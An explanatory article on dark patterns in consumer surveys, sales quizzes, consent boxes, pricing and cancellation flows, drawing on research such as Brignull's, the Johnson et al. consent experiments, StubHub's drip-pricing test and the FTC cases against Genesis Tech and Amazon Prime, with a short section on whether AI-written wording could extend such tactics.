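# Dark patterns in consumer surveys, offers and consent screens, and whether AI-optimised wording could extend them

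## What dark patterns are and how they differ from ordinary persuasion

A dark pattern is a design or wording that steers people into a choice by misleading, pressuring or obstructing them. Examples include a free trial that becomes a paid plan without a clear warning and a cookie banner on which refusing takes far longer than agreeing. Some writers prefer the name "deceptive design". The subject draws on interface design, psychology and consumer law. Distinguishing dark patterns from ordinary persuasion is a persistent difficulty, because sellers have always tried to influence buyers and much of that influence is legitimate.

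A single checkout can contain both ordinary persuasion and dark patterns. In an invented example, a shop offers headphones at $60. The page gives the price, delivery date and return terms, which inform the buyer. It also shows an attractive photograph and an average rating of 4.6 from 2,310 customers, with the bad reviews as easy to open as the good ones. These persuade, but the buyer can weigh or ignore them. Next to the price, a clock counts down from ten minutes beside the words "Sale ends soon". The clock misleads because there is no deadline, and reloading the page resets it to ten minutes. Further down, a pre-ticked box adds a $6 protection plan, and the last page adds a $3 "order processing fee" not shown earlier, so a buyer who skims pays $69.

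The box works because people read quickly, and the fee works because few people abandon a nearly finished purchase over three dollars. Neither involves a false statement. The clock would be useful information if the sale really did end in ten minutes. A screenshot alone can't show whether it does, so an inspector has to reload the page or come back the next day.

### The term and the main families

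Harry Brignull, a user experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, proposed the term on 8 July 2010 in a blog post, *Dark Patterns* (2010). Designers already used the word "antipattern" for bad design that comes from laziness or error. Brignull wanted a name for bad design made carefully, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick people into doing things. The idea covered more than screens from the start, as his first examples included both airlines that put insurance in the basket unasked and supermarkets that bundle goods in different sizes so that shoppers cannot compare prices. He left out outright scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot, and focused on the methods of above-board companies. The public library of examples that he founded the same year is now called Deceptive Patterns, and its page *Dr Harry Brignull* lists European and Californian laws that use the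 vocabulary.

Brignull's catalogue mixed settings, tactics and outcomes, which made its entries hard to compare. In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) tried to organise it better. Over two months they gathered 118 examples, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and the press, and grouped them into five families by the strategy the designer seemed to be following.

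| Family | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts people repeatedly with a request unrelated to their task | Instagram's prompt to turn on notifications, with "Not Now" and "OK" as the only answers |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, to discourage it | An instruction such as "To close your account, call us on weekdays"; Stamps.com required a call in business hours and mentioned this only among its frequently asked questions |
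| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays relevant information | A Boston Globe banner with a price of 99¢, and a sign-up page disclosing that the price covers a four-week trial |
| Interface interference | Favours some options over others through layout or language | "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight", the refusal option for a newsletter on the food site Delish |
| Forced action | Makes one action the condition of another | A Windows 10 shutdown menu offering, in effect, "update and shut down" with no plain "shut down" beside it |

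The examples came from people who already objected to them, so the collection cannot show how common each family is. The families also overlap. Gray and colleagues use one Salesforce screen to illustrate both sneaking and forced action. Before people could leave a mailing list, the screen required them to accept a privacy statement that let Salesforce pass their data to other countries.

*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) later revised this classification, merging 262 entries from eleven academic, practitioner and regulatory lists. It moved nagging under forced action and added a family called social engineering, which covers claims of scarcity, urgency and popularity, along with personalisation and confirmshaming. Confirmshaming means wording the refusal option so that choosing it feels foolish or shameful, as the Delish line does. The new family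 matters for questions about wording because most of its patterns depend more on copywriting than on layout.

### The psychology behind them

Dark patterns exploit the same habits that good designers accommodate. Brignull's A List Apart article *Dark Patterns* (2011) pairs an honest and a deceptive use of each habit. People tend to keep whatever option is already selected, so a designer can protect them from mistakes by preselecting the safe option, or profit from their mistakes by ticking the insurance box in advance. People also do what they see others doing, an effect called social proof. A shop can use it to inform customers with unedited reviews, or to mislead them by displaying hand-picked praise and burying the complaints.

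Framing affects people's choices by presenting the same facts differently. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021), a review of the field's definitions, gives the example of manufacturers who word risk information to soften a safety warning. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. This is why "Don't lose your $10 credit" tends to be more persuasive than "Get $10 off", though the buyer pays the same either way.

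Added effort is the least visible of these mechanisms. Every extra screen, phone call or paragraph takes time and attention, and some people give up. Brignull gives the example of a fee added late in a $20 purchase. A $100 fee would drive customers away, but a fee of a few dollars would not, because starting again on another site is more trouble than the fee is worth. Behavioural economists call such unjustified friction "sludge". They contrast it with a "nudge", which steers people while leaving them free to choose otherwise, as when an employer enrols staff in a retirement plan unless they opt out.

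*Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) distinguishes nudges, which guide people towards choices that benefit them, from dark patterns, which depend on deception and on the seller knowing more than the buyer. Applying this distinction still requires someone to decide what benefits whom. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar treat nudges and sludges as tools, and argue that neither concept supplies a reason for preferring one goal to another. Knowing the psychology behind why a design works therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

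### What makes a pattern dark

Philosophers distinguish persuasion, an open appeal to a person's capacity to decide, from coercion, which relies on force or threat. Manipulation differs from both because it subverts the person's decision-making. Philosophers disagree about whether it must be hidden to count as manipulation, and so do writers on dark patterns. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar compared 19 definitions of dark patterns from research, legislation and official reports. They found no feature common to all of them and concluded that the term covers a family of related concerns. Four tests recur in the debate.

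Intent is closest to Brignull's original idea, and eight of the 19 definitions include it. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) also uses it to separate deceptive patterns from designs that are bad because their makers lacked skill. Intent fits ordinary ideas of blame, but outsiders rarely have evidence of it, and a customer who misreads a double negative loses the same money whether or not the designer meant to confuse them. Gray and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the term regardless of the designer's intent.

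Deception means causing a false belief, whether by a false statement, a misleading impression or an omission. It is often the easiest test to apply, since an inspector can compare the words with the facts, but it doesn't cover everything people call a dark pattern. In 2018, Gray and colleagues defined dark patterns as deceptive functionality, yet included nagging among them. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar point out that nagging need not deceive anyone. Forced action can also be truthful.

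Under a welfare test, a design is a dark pattern if it benefits the company but harms the customer through lost money, lost privacy or wasted attention. The harm is hard to measure because there is no clear baseline to compare it with. People's preferences vary and shift, and all marketing shapes them to some degree. Dark patterns can also harm third parties such as honest shops, because shoppers who have learned to distrust "only 2 left" will ignore the notice even when it is true.

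The final test is autonomy, the right to act on one's own reasons. A design fails if it leads people to choices they would not otherwise have made, or if it hides an option or makes it burdensome. The test does not involve weighing harms against benefits. It covers nearly everything people complain about, but it also covers automatic enrolment in a retirement plan, which many would consider helpful. Good advertisements change choices too, so somebody has to decide how much influence is too much.

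The answers can differ widely, as the Delish refusal line shows. Someone evidently chose the wording to make refusal unpleasant, so it meets the test of intent. It deceives nobody, because readers can see both options and know what each one does. Any harm to welfare is slight, because a free newsletter requires only an email address and a little attention, and a reader who likes recipes may be glad of it. Whether the line harms autonomy depends on how much weight a small humiliation deserves when refusing still takes one click. Philosophers who think manipulation must be hidden would not call the line manipulative, while those who think it can be open could. If a shop used the same kind of sentence to sell the $6 protection plan, the psychological mechanism would be identical, but the verdict on welfare could well change.

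For someone judging a real screen, the label "dark pattern" is less useful than separate findings about what a typical reader would believe, what the user gives up with each option, and how much harder it is to refuse than to accept. They can usually leave the question of intent until somebody has access to the company's records.

### Why small changes of wording are worth money

Companies measure their wording by its conversion rate, the share of people shown a page or message who do what the seller wants. In retail, it usually means the share of customers who start shopping on a site and go on to buy, which is how the consulting firm BCG (2023) uses it. To find out whether a change raises the rate, a company runs an A/B test. It shows the existing version to one randomly chosen group and the altered version to another, then compares the two rates. Because the groups are chosen at random,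 a difference too large to be luck must come from the change.

The standard example comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening advertisement headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. The change was not deceptive, but it stayed in a queue for more than six months until an engineer tried it. Kohavi and Thomke (2017) report in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* that it took a few days' work and raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States.

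Gains that large are very unusual, but even small ones can be valuable to a shop with many visitors. Suppose a shop has a million visitors a month and an average order of $50. Raising its conversion rate from 3.0% to 3.1% brings in 1,000 more orders and $50,000 more in monthly sales. A shop with 2,000 visitors would get only two more orders from the same improvement and could not tell them from chance. Familiar pressure tactics have similarly modest effects. Marketing Dive reports that Qubit, which sells personalisation software, drew on data from more than two billion shopping journeys and found average uplifts of 2.9% from low-stock notices, 2.3% from social proof and 1.5% from time limits.

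Nobody can reliably predict which change will work. According to Kohavi and Thomke, only 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing produce positive results. BCG and the e-commerce company Shopify examined more than 100 variables across 220,000 shopping sites, and no single variable explained more than 1.4% of the variation in conversion rates. It is therefore rational to test many versions, and large technology companies each run more than 10,000 experiments a year.

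An A/B test judged by conversion rate does not distinguish customers who were misled from those who were persuaded. Brignull's 2011 article compares three forms that ask for permission to send marketing. The first has plain boxes that people tick to opt in, and the second requires a yes or no before they can continue. The third has two boxes, only one of which is worded with a double negative, so ticking both or neither gives some permission. Brignull expected the confusing form to win an A/B test, and warned that careless testing could push the whole web towards dark patterns. He reasoned from how people read and reported no trial, but the reasoning is sound, and testing could have this effect without anyone intending to deceive.

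In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu warn that a site judged by revenue alone could end up covered in advertisements. They describe how Bing weighs revenue against signs that users are starting to leave. This protects people from annoyances they notice, but it does much less for the buyer who never notices the $3 fee and so has no reason to leave.

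### The claim about AI

Testing different versions of wording has long been cheap, but until recently a person had to write each version. The claim that AI extends dark patterns starts from the fact that AI can now write the versions. It combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that AI makes manipulative wording cheaper to produce, more deceptive and more personal.

One argument is that language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate more, can cheaply supply endless variants for software to test. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar noted in 2021 that researchers already saw automated generation and testing as a difference between dark patterns and older forms of hard selling. When most ideas fail, testing more of them improves the odds of finding one that sells, whether or not it is honest.

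The stronger claim, about deception, is that AI-written pages mislead more than human-written ones even when nobody asks for deception, either because models imitate the pages they learned from or because software rewards whatever gets people to buy or sign up. *Deception at Scale* (2025) looked for deceptive designs in about a thousand shopping-page components generated by language models. Such a count can show that the problem exists, but showing that AI makes it worse requires a comparison with what human designers produce from the same brief.

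Personalised wording is text chosen or written for one person using data about that person. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in 2013 that online sellers could learn which techniques work on each customer and adjust them accordingly, which a physical shop could hardly do. Evidence that personalisation works has to show that personalised wording sells more than the best single message the company could have shown to everybody, because outselling a bland generic message proves little.

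## How to judge a consumer survey or sales quiz

Anyone judging a survey should ask what it is for before looking at individual questions. "Why are you leaving?" is ordinary research in an optional email to former customers, but it is an obstacle on a screen that customers must complete before they can close an account.

A company that wants to measure opinion has a reason to word its questions neutrally, since flattering answers would mislead it. A company that wants a favourable statistic for an advertisement has a reason to slant them. Other questionnaires exist to collect personal data, to sell something or to delay a cancellation. The purpose is usually clear from what the company does with the answers. If it would do the same thing whatever people answered, it isn't measuring anything. Opinion research combines many people's answers and seldom needs names. A data-gathering form requires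 an email address or phone number, and a sales quiz leads to a price.

### Faults in the wording

A leading question suggests the answer its author wants. "How much did you enjoy our faster delivery?" assumes both that delivery was faster and that the customer enjoyed it. A loaded question contains an emotionally charged word. The best-known evidence that one word can matter comes from a split-sample experiment, in which pollsters put two versions of a question to comparable groups. In 1940 they asked one group of Americans whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should "allow" them. Donald Rugg reported in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941) that 46% of the first group would forbid the speeches and 62% of the second would not allow them, although the two answers mean the same thing.

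Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser again found a gap between answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions in the 1970s. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later traced much of it to people without strong views, who tend to answer "no" to both versions because forbidding and allowing both sound like taking a stand. A trade group hoping to report public opposition to a ban would therefore do better to use "forbid" than "allow", and could do so without stating anything false.

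Double negatives can lead people to give the opposite of the answer they intend. In 1992 the Roper polling organisation asked Americans whether it seemed possible or impossible that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened. About 22% said it seemed possible, which caused considerable alarm. When Roper asked a clearer question in 1994, the figure fell to about 1%.

Earlier questions in a survey change how people think about later ones. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether their country should admit communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. About 36% agreed when this question came first. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters on the same terms, 73% agreed, presumably because they wanted to be even-handed. Similarly, a shop can raise its overall rating by first asking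 customers about its charity work.

An unbalanced answer scale offers more favourable options than unfavourable ones. Suppose 50 out of 100 customers are pleased, 20 are displeased and 30 are indifferent. A scale with a neutral middle option would show 50% satisfied. If the only choices are "extremely satisfied", "very satisfied", "somewhat satisfied" and "dissatisfied", most of the 30 will probably settle for "somewhat satisfied", and the company can advertise a figure close to 80%.

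Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and about 60% did. They asked another group whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% did. Asking people to choose between the two statements avoids the problem. An advertised statistic such as "four in five customers agree" is therefore weak evidence without the exact question, the answer options, the questions that came before it and the number of people who answered.

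### One consent box worded four ways

Years before Brignull wrote about confusing permission boxes, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse tested similar ones in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002). They asked 277 members of an online panel whether they would accept invitations to more health surveys, and showed each person one of four versions of a tick box, chosen at random. The table gives the share who ended up agreeing.

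| Words beside the box | Box starts empty | Box starts ticked |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me about more health surveys." | 48.2% | 73.8% |
| "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys." | 96.3% | 69.2% |

Both versions start with an empty box and offer the same choice on almost identical screens, yet agreement doubles in the second. Doing nothing counts as refusal in the first version (an opt-in) and as consent in the second (an opt-out).

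Inattention explains only part of the difference, because nearly half of the first group ticked the box. If everyone had ignored the empty boxes, agreement would have been zero in the first version and 100% in the second. When the boxes were ticked in advance, the two wordings produced similar rates of agreement, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that a visible tick alerts some people to the decision. They found no sign that experienced internet users or better-educated people were less affected, though with about 70 people in each group they could have missed a modest difference.

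Neither 48.2% nor 96.3% can be called the panel's true preference. If a company uses an opt-out box and reports that "96% of our customers chose to hear from us", the figure reflects the form as much as the customers' preferences. *On Site*, the researchers' shorter account of the work, also cautions that a high rate of consent does not mean the resulting list contains valuable customers.

A second experiment replaced the tick box with "Yes" and "No" buttons, so that people could see both answers. Some of the 235 participants found an answer already selected. Others found neither selected and had to choose before they could submit the form. In *Defaults versus framing* (2023), Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues later repeated this experiment with 1,920 Americans. The percentages are again the shares who agreed to be contacted.

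| Study | Statement | Nothing selected | Refusal selected in advance | Agreement selected in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | "Notify me" | 88.5% | 59.9% | 89.2% |
| Johnson and colleagues | "Do NOT notify me" | 70.8% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | "Notify me" | 93.4% | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | "Do NOT notify me" | 25.3% | 33.6% | 27.6% |

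In the 2002 study, the answer selected in advance had a larger effect than the wording, at about 30 percentage points. But the study had only about 39 people per version, so its estimates were imprecise. In the much bigger replication, the answer selected in advance had no overall effect, while the wording had a large one, with 91.7% agreeing when the statement was positive and 28.9% when it was negative. The same replication did find an effect of defaults on organ donation, where 73.5% agreed to be donors when the form had "Yes" selected in advance and 62.5% when it had "No".

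Confusion probably explains why agreement collapsed under "Do NOT notify me". Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt this because agreement was similarly low in all three negative versions, but a confusing sentence could lower all three equally. Their form first asked whether people would be interested in being notified, then put "Yes" and "No" under the words "Do NOT notify me", so anyone who clicked "Yes" to answer the first question counted as refusing. The same mistake would explain a puzzling result from a further test, which offered information about organ donation. In that test, 24.9% accepted under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative, as we would expect if people clicked "No" to decline and the form counted them as accepting.

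A negatively worded checkbox can lead people to consent or refuse without meaning to. A reviewer can check the wording by writing out in plain words what each possible action does, including doing nothing. Johnson and colleagues recommend showing both answers with neither preselected and requiring a choice.

### Selling and fundraising disguised as research

Researchers call selling disguised as research "sugging" and fundraising disguised as research "frugging". A caller who asks for "two minutes for a survey on home energy" may be looking for homeowners with old boilers to sell to. A charity or political party may post a "national survey" of six questions that all invite the same answer, with a donation form at the bottom. These practices exploit people's willingness to help with research and make it harder for real researchers to find volunteers.

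The International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a global association for the research industry, publish a joint code of conduct that requires researchers to keep research separate from advertising, direct marketing and selling to participants, and not to misrepresent those activities as research. The code binds only those who accept it, so a seller who never claimed to belong to the industry can ignore it, but it is still a useful standard for judging a survey. An organisation doing research should be able to name who commissioned the survey and explain what will happen to the answers, and it should leave participants alone afterwards unless they agree otherwise.

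"Reward" surveys add a prize. In an invented but typical case, a message with a supermarket's logo, sent by someone with no connection to the supermarket, promises a $100 gift card for answering five questions about shopping. Nobody reads the answers, and everyone who finishes wins. To receive the card, the winner must pay $4.95 for postage, and the small print under the payment form enrols them in a monthly subscription.

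Many honest survey panels pay small sums, and the panel in the 2002 experiment offered prizes for future surveys, so payment alone is not suspicious. The warning signs are a reward far too large for five minutes' work and a request for card details, since research organisations have no reason to charge participants.

### How a sales quiz works

A sales quiz is a questionnaire presented as an assessment or survey that leads to a paid offer. Some are useful. An optician's website, for example, may ask about face shape and budget, then show suitable frames with their prices. Others exist mainly to bring people to the payment page in a mood to buy.

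A large case shows the second kind in detail. On 2 June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued 15 companies and eight people over subscriptions sold by a group called Genesis Tech. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) summarised the case as a $1.99 charge that becomes $45 a month and a personality quiz that ends at a card form, which appears to combine different products. In the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the $1.99 charge is for PDF Guru, a document editor that has no quiz and renews at $49.99 a month. The quiz and the $45 charge belong to Nebula, an astrology service, where a visitor might choose to pay $5 for a reading and then owe $45 every 30 days.

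Four of the five product lines in the complaint use quizzes. The FTC describes Wisey in the most detail. It is an online programme for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the FTC captured its pages in October 2024. The following account is the FTC's, and the court has not yet ruled on it.

The sales quiz approach begins with easy questions. Wisey's advertisements asked "How rare is your ADHD type?" and led to a "1-minute ADHD test" that opened by asking for the visitor's gender. Visitors could answer with one click, and they saw the prices much later.

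Each answer then adds to the effort a visitor has put in. Wisey placed slides of encouragement and marketing claims between its questions. The FTC argues that an opening task such as a quiz gives people a reason to continue, because stopping would waste the work they have done. PDF Guru did the same without a quiz, by letting people upload and edit a document before showing them a price.

The quiz then gives a result that seems personal. According to the FTC, Wisey told every visitor that they struggled with ADHD to some extent. It told even those who reported no symptoms that they had low-level ADHD, with below-average life satisfaction and self-confidence. Visitors then entered a name and email address to receive a "personal ADHD Management plan".

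The payment page opened with a ten-minute countdown. Visitors who hesitated could spin a discount wheel, which always landed on the biggest discount, 67%, and reset the countdown. The page quoted prices per day, all under a dollar, and preselected the one-month plan. A notice that the $19.99 plan would renew at $59.99 every month appeared beneath the purchase button, in grey on grey and the smallest type on the page. The card form that followed did not mention renewal. This was a negative option, an offer that treats silence as agreement to be charged.

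On the same page, Wisey claimed that 83% of users had managed their ADHD within 30 days. A reader cannot judge that figure without knowing how many users answered, what Wisey asked them and whether the figure included those who had given up. Buyers all received the same library of general videos and articles, none of which mentioned ADHD. Those who emailed to cancel often got no reply, or a demand to justify their decision. Wisey took more than $15.4 million from US customers through PayPal between January 2023 and August 2025.

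The other quizzes also appeared to analyse each visitor. Nebula asked visitors to upload a photograph of a hand and played an animation while it supposedly read the palm. Lumi, a fashion service, showed progress bars as it "analysed" a visitor's style. MadMuscles, a fitness app, showed a loading bar and then announced a tailored plan, but customers complained that the content was generic and sometimes contradicted their answers, such as meat-based meal plans for vegans. Sellers can use quiz answers to tailor an offer, but the FTC alleges that these sellers mostly used them to make their offers seem tailored.

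The complaint's screenshots are strong evidence of what the pages contained on the days the FTC captured them, and they show that some disclosure existed. *FTC Continues Crackdown on Subscription Businesses* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, explains the FTC's theory that quizzes, progress bars and timers form part of the overall message, so an accurate notice at the end may not correct the impression they created. The allegations about what customers believed, and how often support staff ignored them, depend on complaints and testimony not yet tested at trial.

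The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order on 4 June 2026. Ten defendants at first opposed a longer order and then agreed to one, which the court entered on 30 June. The other thirteen, including the two founders, did not appear. The court's *Preliminary Injunction as to Non-Stipulating Defendants* (2026), dated 2 July, bars those thirteen from charging people without clear terms and informed consent, and keeps their assets frozen. The judge found good cause to believe that they had broken the law and that the FTC was likely to win, but this finding is provisional and was made without a written defence from any of them. The FTC listed the case as pending in early July.

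### What to check and what to rule out

A judge can inspect most surveys and quizzes from the outside in under an hour.

1. Record every screen from the advertisement to the last page, with the date, and note where the first price or request for contact details appears.
2. Write down who is asking, what they say the answers are for and what they actually do with them.
3. Read each question for the wording faults, then reverse it. If "forbid" becomes "allow", or "agree" becomes a choice between two statements, would people plausibly answer differently?
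4. For each box or button, write out what the company will do if the person ticks it, leaves it alone or closes the page.
5. Take the quiz twice with opposite answers, in separate private browser windows. Compare the results, the recommended product and the price.
6. Stop before paying and compare the main price with the smallest text on the page, looking for a renewal.

The fifth check is the most informative for a sales quiz. If a person with every symptom and a person with none both receive a diagnosis and the same $19.99 plan, their answers probably didn't affect the result. Two attempts aren't enough to be sure, because a shop with only three products may honestly recommend the same one to very different people. A few more attempts with varied answers are usually enough.

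Many faults have innocent explanations. Roper's 1992 question about the Holocaust was badly drafted, but Roper had no wish to find deniers. A small shop may have copied a lopsided satisfaction scale from a template, or left a box ticked because its form software ticks it by default. A progress bar may reflect real processing. A company may ask departing customers for their reasons because it wants to fix something, in which case it will let them skip the question.

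One way to tell careless drafting from deliberate design is to check whom the errors favour. Careless drafting should sometimes hurt the company, by losing consents it could have had or understating its customers' satisfaction. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation when eight faults in one questionnaire all favour the seller. The company's response to criticism is also evidence. Roper rewrote its question and published the new result. The FTC alleges that the Genesis Tech companies received frequent complaints from customers and warnings from service providers, and responded by launching new products under new company names.

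## How to judge an offer, a free trial and a cancellation path

Most offers don't include a quiz, but an inspector can record them in the same way, screen by screen from the advertisement onwards. For a subscription, the record should continue past the payment page, because some of the worst problems appear only when a trial ends or a customer tries to cancel. To check for these, it is worth opening a new account, paying with a real card and then cancelling.

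### Claims about stock, time and price

Much of what a seller says before a purchase is a claim of fact, and the seller usually has a record that would confirm or refute it. Outsiders rarely see these records but can catch many false claims without them.

| Claim or tactic | What an outsider can do | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Only 2 left" | Try to put three in the basket, and come back over several days | The stock count when the page displayed the notice |
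| "Sale ends in 10:00" | Let the clock run out, reload the page and compare the price, then try another device | The scheduled end of the sale and the prices charged afterwards |
| "Was $120, now $60" | Look for older copies of the page in a web archive or price-tracking service | The dates on which the seller charged $120, and how many it sold |
| A plan that looks like poor value beside the others | Work out what each plan costs for the same use | Sales of every plan, with and without the poor one on the page |

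A failed check isn't proof of deceit. A shop may have two left at the sale price and more at the full price. A ticket site may run a clock because it is holding seats while the buyer pays. If so, the seats should go back on sale when the time runs out. A claim can also pass the check and still mislead. If a sale ends at midnight as advertised and another starts a minute later at the same price, buyers who hurried gained nothing.

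A reference price is the higher figure, often crossed out, that makes the current price look like a saving. Suppose a shop charged $120 for a jacket for two weeks of the past year and $60 for the other fifty. The $60 "sale" price is the usual price, even though the shop did once charge $120. The most informative figure is therefore the price at which the shop sold most of its jackets. A manufacturer's recommended price is even weaker evidence, because shops may never have charged it.

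A decoy is an option that a seller includes to make another look better, expecting few people to choose it. A streaming service might sell a basic plan at $8 and a premium plan at $15, then add a "standard" plan at $14 that offers little more than the basic one. This makes the premium plan look like a bargain. Buyers can see every price, and the prices are true, so the case for calling this a dark pattern is weaker than for a false countdown clock. If the standard plan works as a decoy, sales figures should show hardly anyone buying it but more people choosing premium when it is on the page.

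Sellers can combine these tactics. In August 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub, a marketplace for reselling event tickets, over practices that Deceptive Patterns lists as hidden fees, countdown timers and fake scarcity. Those are allegations, but a large experiment on StubHub's own site also studied fees.

### Late fees at StubHub

In January 2014, StubHub began showing buyers the full price from the start. Between 19 and 31 August 2015 it tested drip pricing, in which a seller reveals compulsory fees late in the purchase. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. StubHub randomly assigned half of its US visitors to pages that listed tickets without its fee, which was 15% of the ticket price plus any delivery charge. These visitors saw the total only at the checkout, after choosing a ticket. The other half saw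 full prices throughout, with a notice that they included everything. Several million people took part, and any given ticket cost both groups the same in the end.

Blake and colleagues found that visitors who saw the fees late were 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more. The 14% is a relative increase, because StubHub kept its conversion rate confidential. For example, if 5.0% of visitors bought when they saw full prices upfront, 5.7% would buy when they saw the fees late.

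Spending rose more than the number of purchases did because people also chose more expensive seats. A buyer with a $100 budget may choose a ticket listed at $100 and learn only at the checkout that a fee raises the price to $115. To stay within budget, the buyer would have to go back and find a ticket listed at about $87, and many people don't. The move to more expensive seats accounted for at least 28% of the extra revenue. The true share is probably higher, because showing fees late also drew in buyers of cheaper tickets, who lowered the average price.

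People who saw full prices were more likely to leave before looking at any ticket, while people in the late-fee group were more likely to leave at the checkout. The late-fee group also returned to the listings more often, which suggests that they found it harder to compare prices. Showing fees late affected experienced users too, though less. Somebody who used both a phone and a laptop could have landed in both groups, which is a weakness of the design. StubHub avoided this in an earlier experiment in 2012 by varying the fee display between events instead of visitors, and the results were similar.

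After the 2015 experiment, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across its whole site. Steve Tadelis, one of the researchers, said he could see no good reason for any country to allow the practice, according to *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021). In June 2019, Canada's Competition Bureau fined StubHub's competitor Ticketmaster $4 million over misleading fees shown late in the purchase.

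Revealing a fee late does not always raise sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which hid a surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people started a purchase, but more also gave up when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. The result may differ from StubHub's because a cinemagoer has only one price to reconsider, while a StubHub buyer has to search through the seats again.

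An inspector can compare the first price shown with the total just before payment. The delivery charge may depend on the address, so a shop can have a good reason to add it later. The shop has no such reason to leave out a compulsory fee that it could have calculated from the start.

### Extras and refusals

To find pre-ticked extras, an inspector can add one product to the basket, accept every default setting and check whether the final order includes anything else. The inspector should check more than tick boxes, because a preselected delivery method can also add a subscription.

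An inspector can test for confirmshaming by replacing the refusal wording with a plain "No thanks" and checking whether the buyer loses any information. Replacing "Continue without insurance" would remove a reminder of what the buyer is giving up, while replacing "No, I don't care about protecting my family" would remove only the shame. The inspector should also check whether the refusal line is true and whether the accept button's label describes what the button does.

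### How people joined Amazon Prime

Amazon's Prime membership includes faster delivery and video streaming. In 2023 it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, usually after a free 30-day trial. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. The details come from the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023). Its conclusions, like those in the Genesis Tech complaint, are one side's case.

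Shoppers without Prime had to go through a page about it on the way to checkout. In May 2018 the page had a large orange button that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a Prime trial, even if the shopper then abandoned the order. A grey box under the button mentioned Prime, but a hurried shopper could easily mistake the button for a choice of delivery speed. To refuse, shoppers had to click a smaller blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom.

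That refusal line is a clear case of confirmshaming. It may also have been misleading for some orders because, according to the later settlement, a customer might have received free, fast shipping on some purchases without Prime.

Another version of the checkout, which Amazon dropped by October 2022, preselected "FREE Same-Day Delivery with a free trial of Amazon Prime". Anyone who didn't want Prime had to choose a different delivery option. That page didn't show the price of Prime or its renewal terms, and the payment page after it didn't mention Prime. On the next page, shoppers could start or decline the trial, and the price was shown, with the renewal terms in small print. The order total on the last page didn't include the membership fee, since the first charge was a month away.

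The FTC also alleged that people trying to sign up for Prime Video, a cheaper streaming plan, ended up with the full Prime membership unless they found a "Change" button beside the plan. On phones, shoppers often had to scroll past the sign-up button to find the renewal terms.

Some pages had become clearer by the time of the amended complaint. Existing customers saw a plain "No thanks" and were told that Prime "auto-renews for just $14.99/month" after the trial. A fair page today is therefore weak evidence of what customers saw two years ago.

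### How people left Amazon Prime

From 2016 until about April 2023, customers who wanted to cancel Amazon Prime had to either contact customer service or use an online process that the company called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling on a computer took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options.

Customers first had to find the Prime account page, which was the eleventh link in the third column of a menu. There they opened "Manage Membership" and chose "End Membership", which only opened the first of three further pages. That page showed the benefits they had used, with links to deals, videos and music. Clicking any of those links took them out of the cancellation process. The three buttons at the bottom were "Remind Me Later", "Keep My Benefits" and "Continue to Cancel".

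The next page offered annual payment at a lower overall price, along with discounts for students and people receiving government assistance. Customers who still wanted to leave clicked "Continue to Cancel" again. The last page had five options: a reminder, keeping the membership, pausing it, ending it on the renewal date and, at the bottom, "End Now".

The FTC emphasised that only "End Now" cancelled Amazon Prime immediately, which is correct but slightly harsh, because ending on the renewal date also stopped future charges. The stronger criticism is that people had to say three times that they wanted to cancel before they reached either option. On a phone the process took at least eight pages, and people who had joined through a Fire TV device could not cancel on it.

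### What Amazon's staff knew

In this case the FTC had internal documents that outsiders usually lack. When Amazon asked customers why they were cancelling, one answer they gave was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". The public complaint omits the share of customers who gave this answer. According to a 2018 document, the sign-up button did not make clear that people were joining Prime, and customers missed the option to decline.

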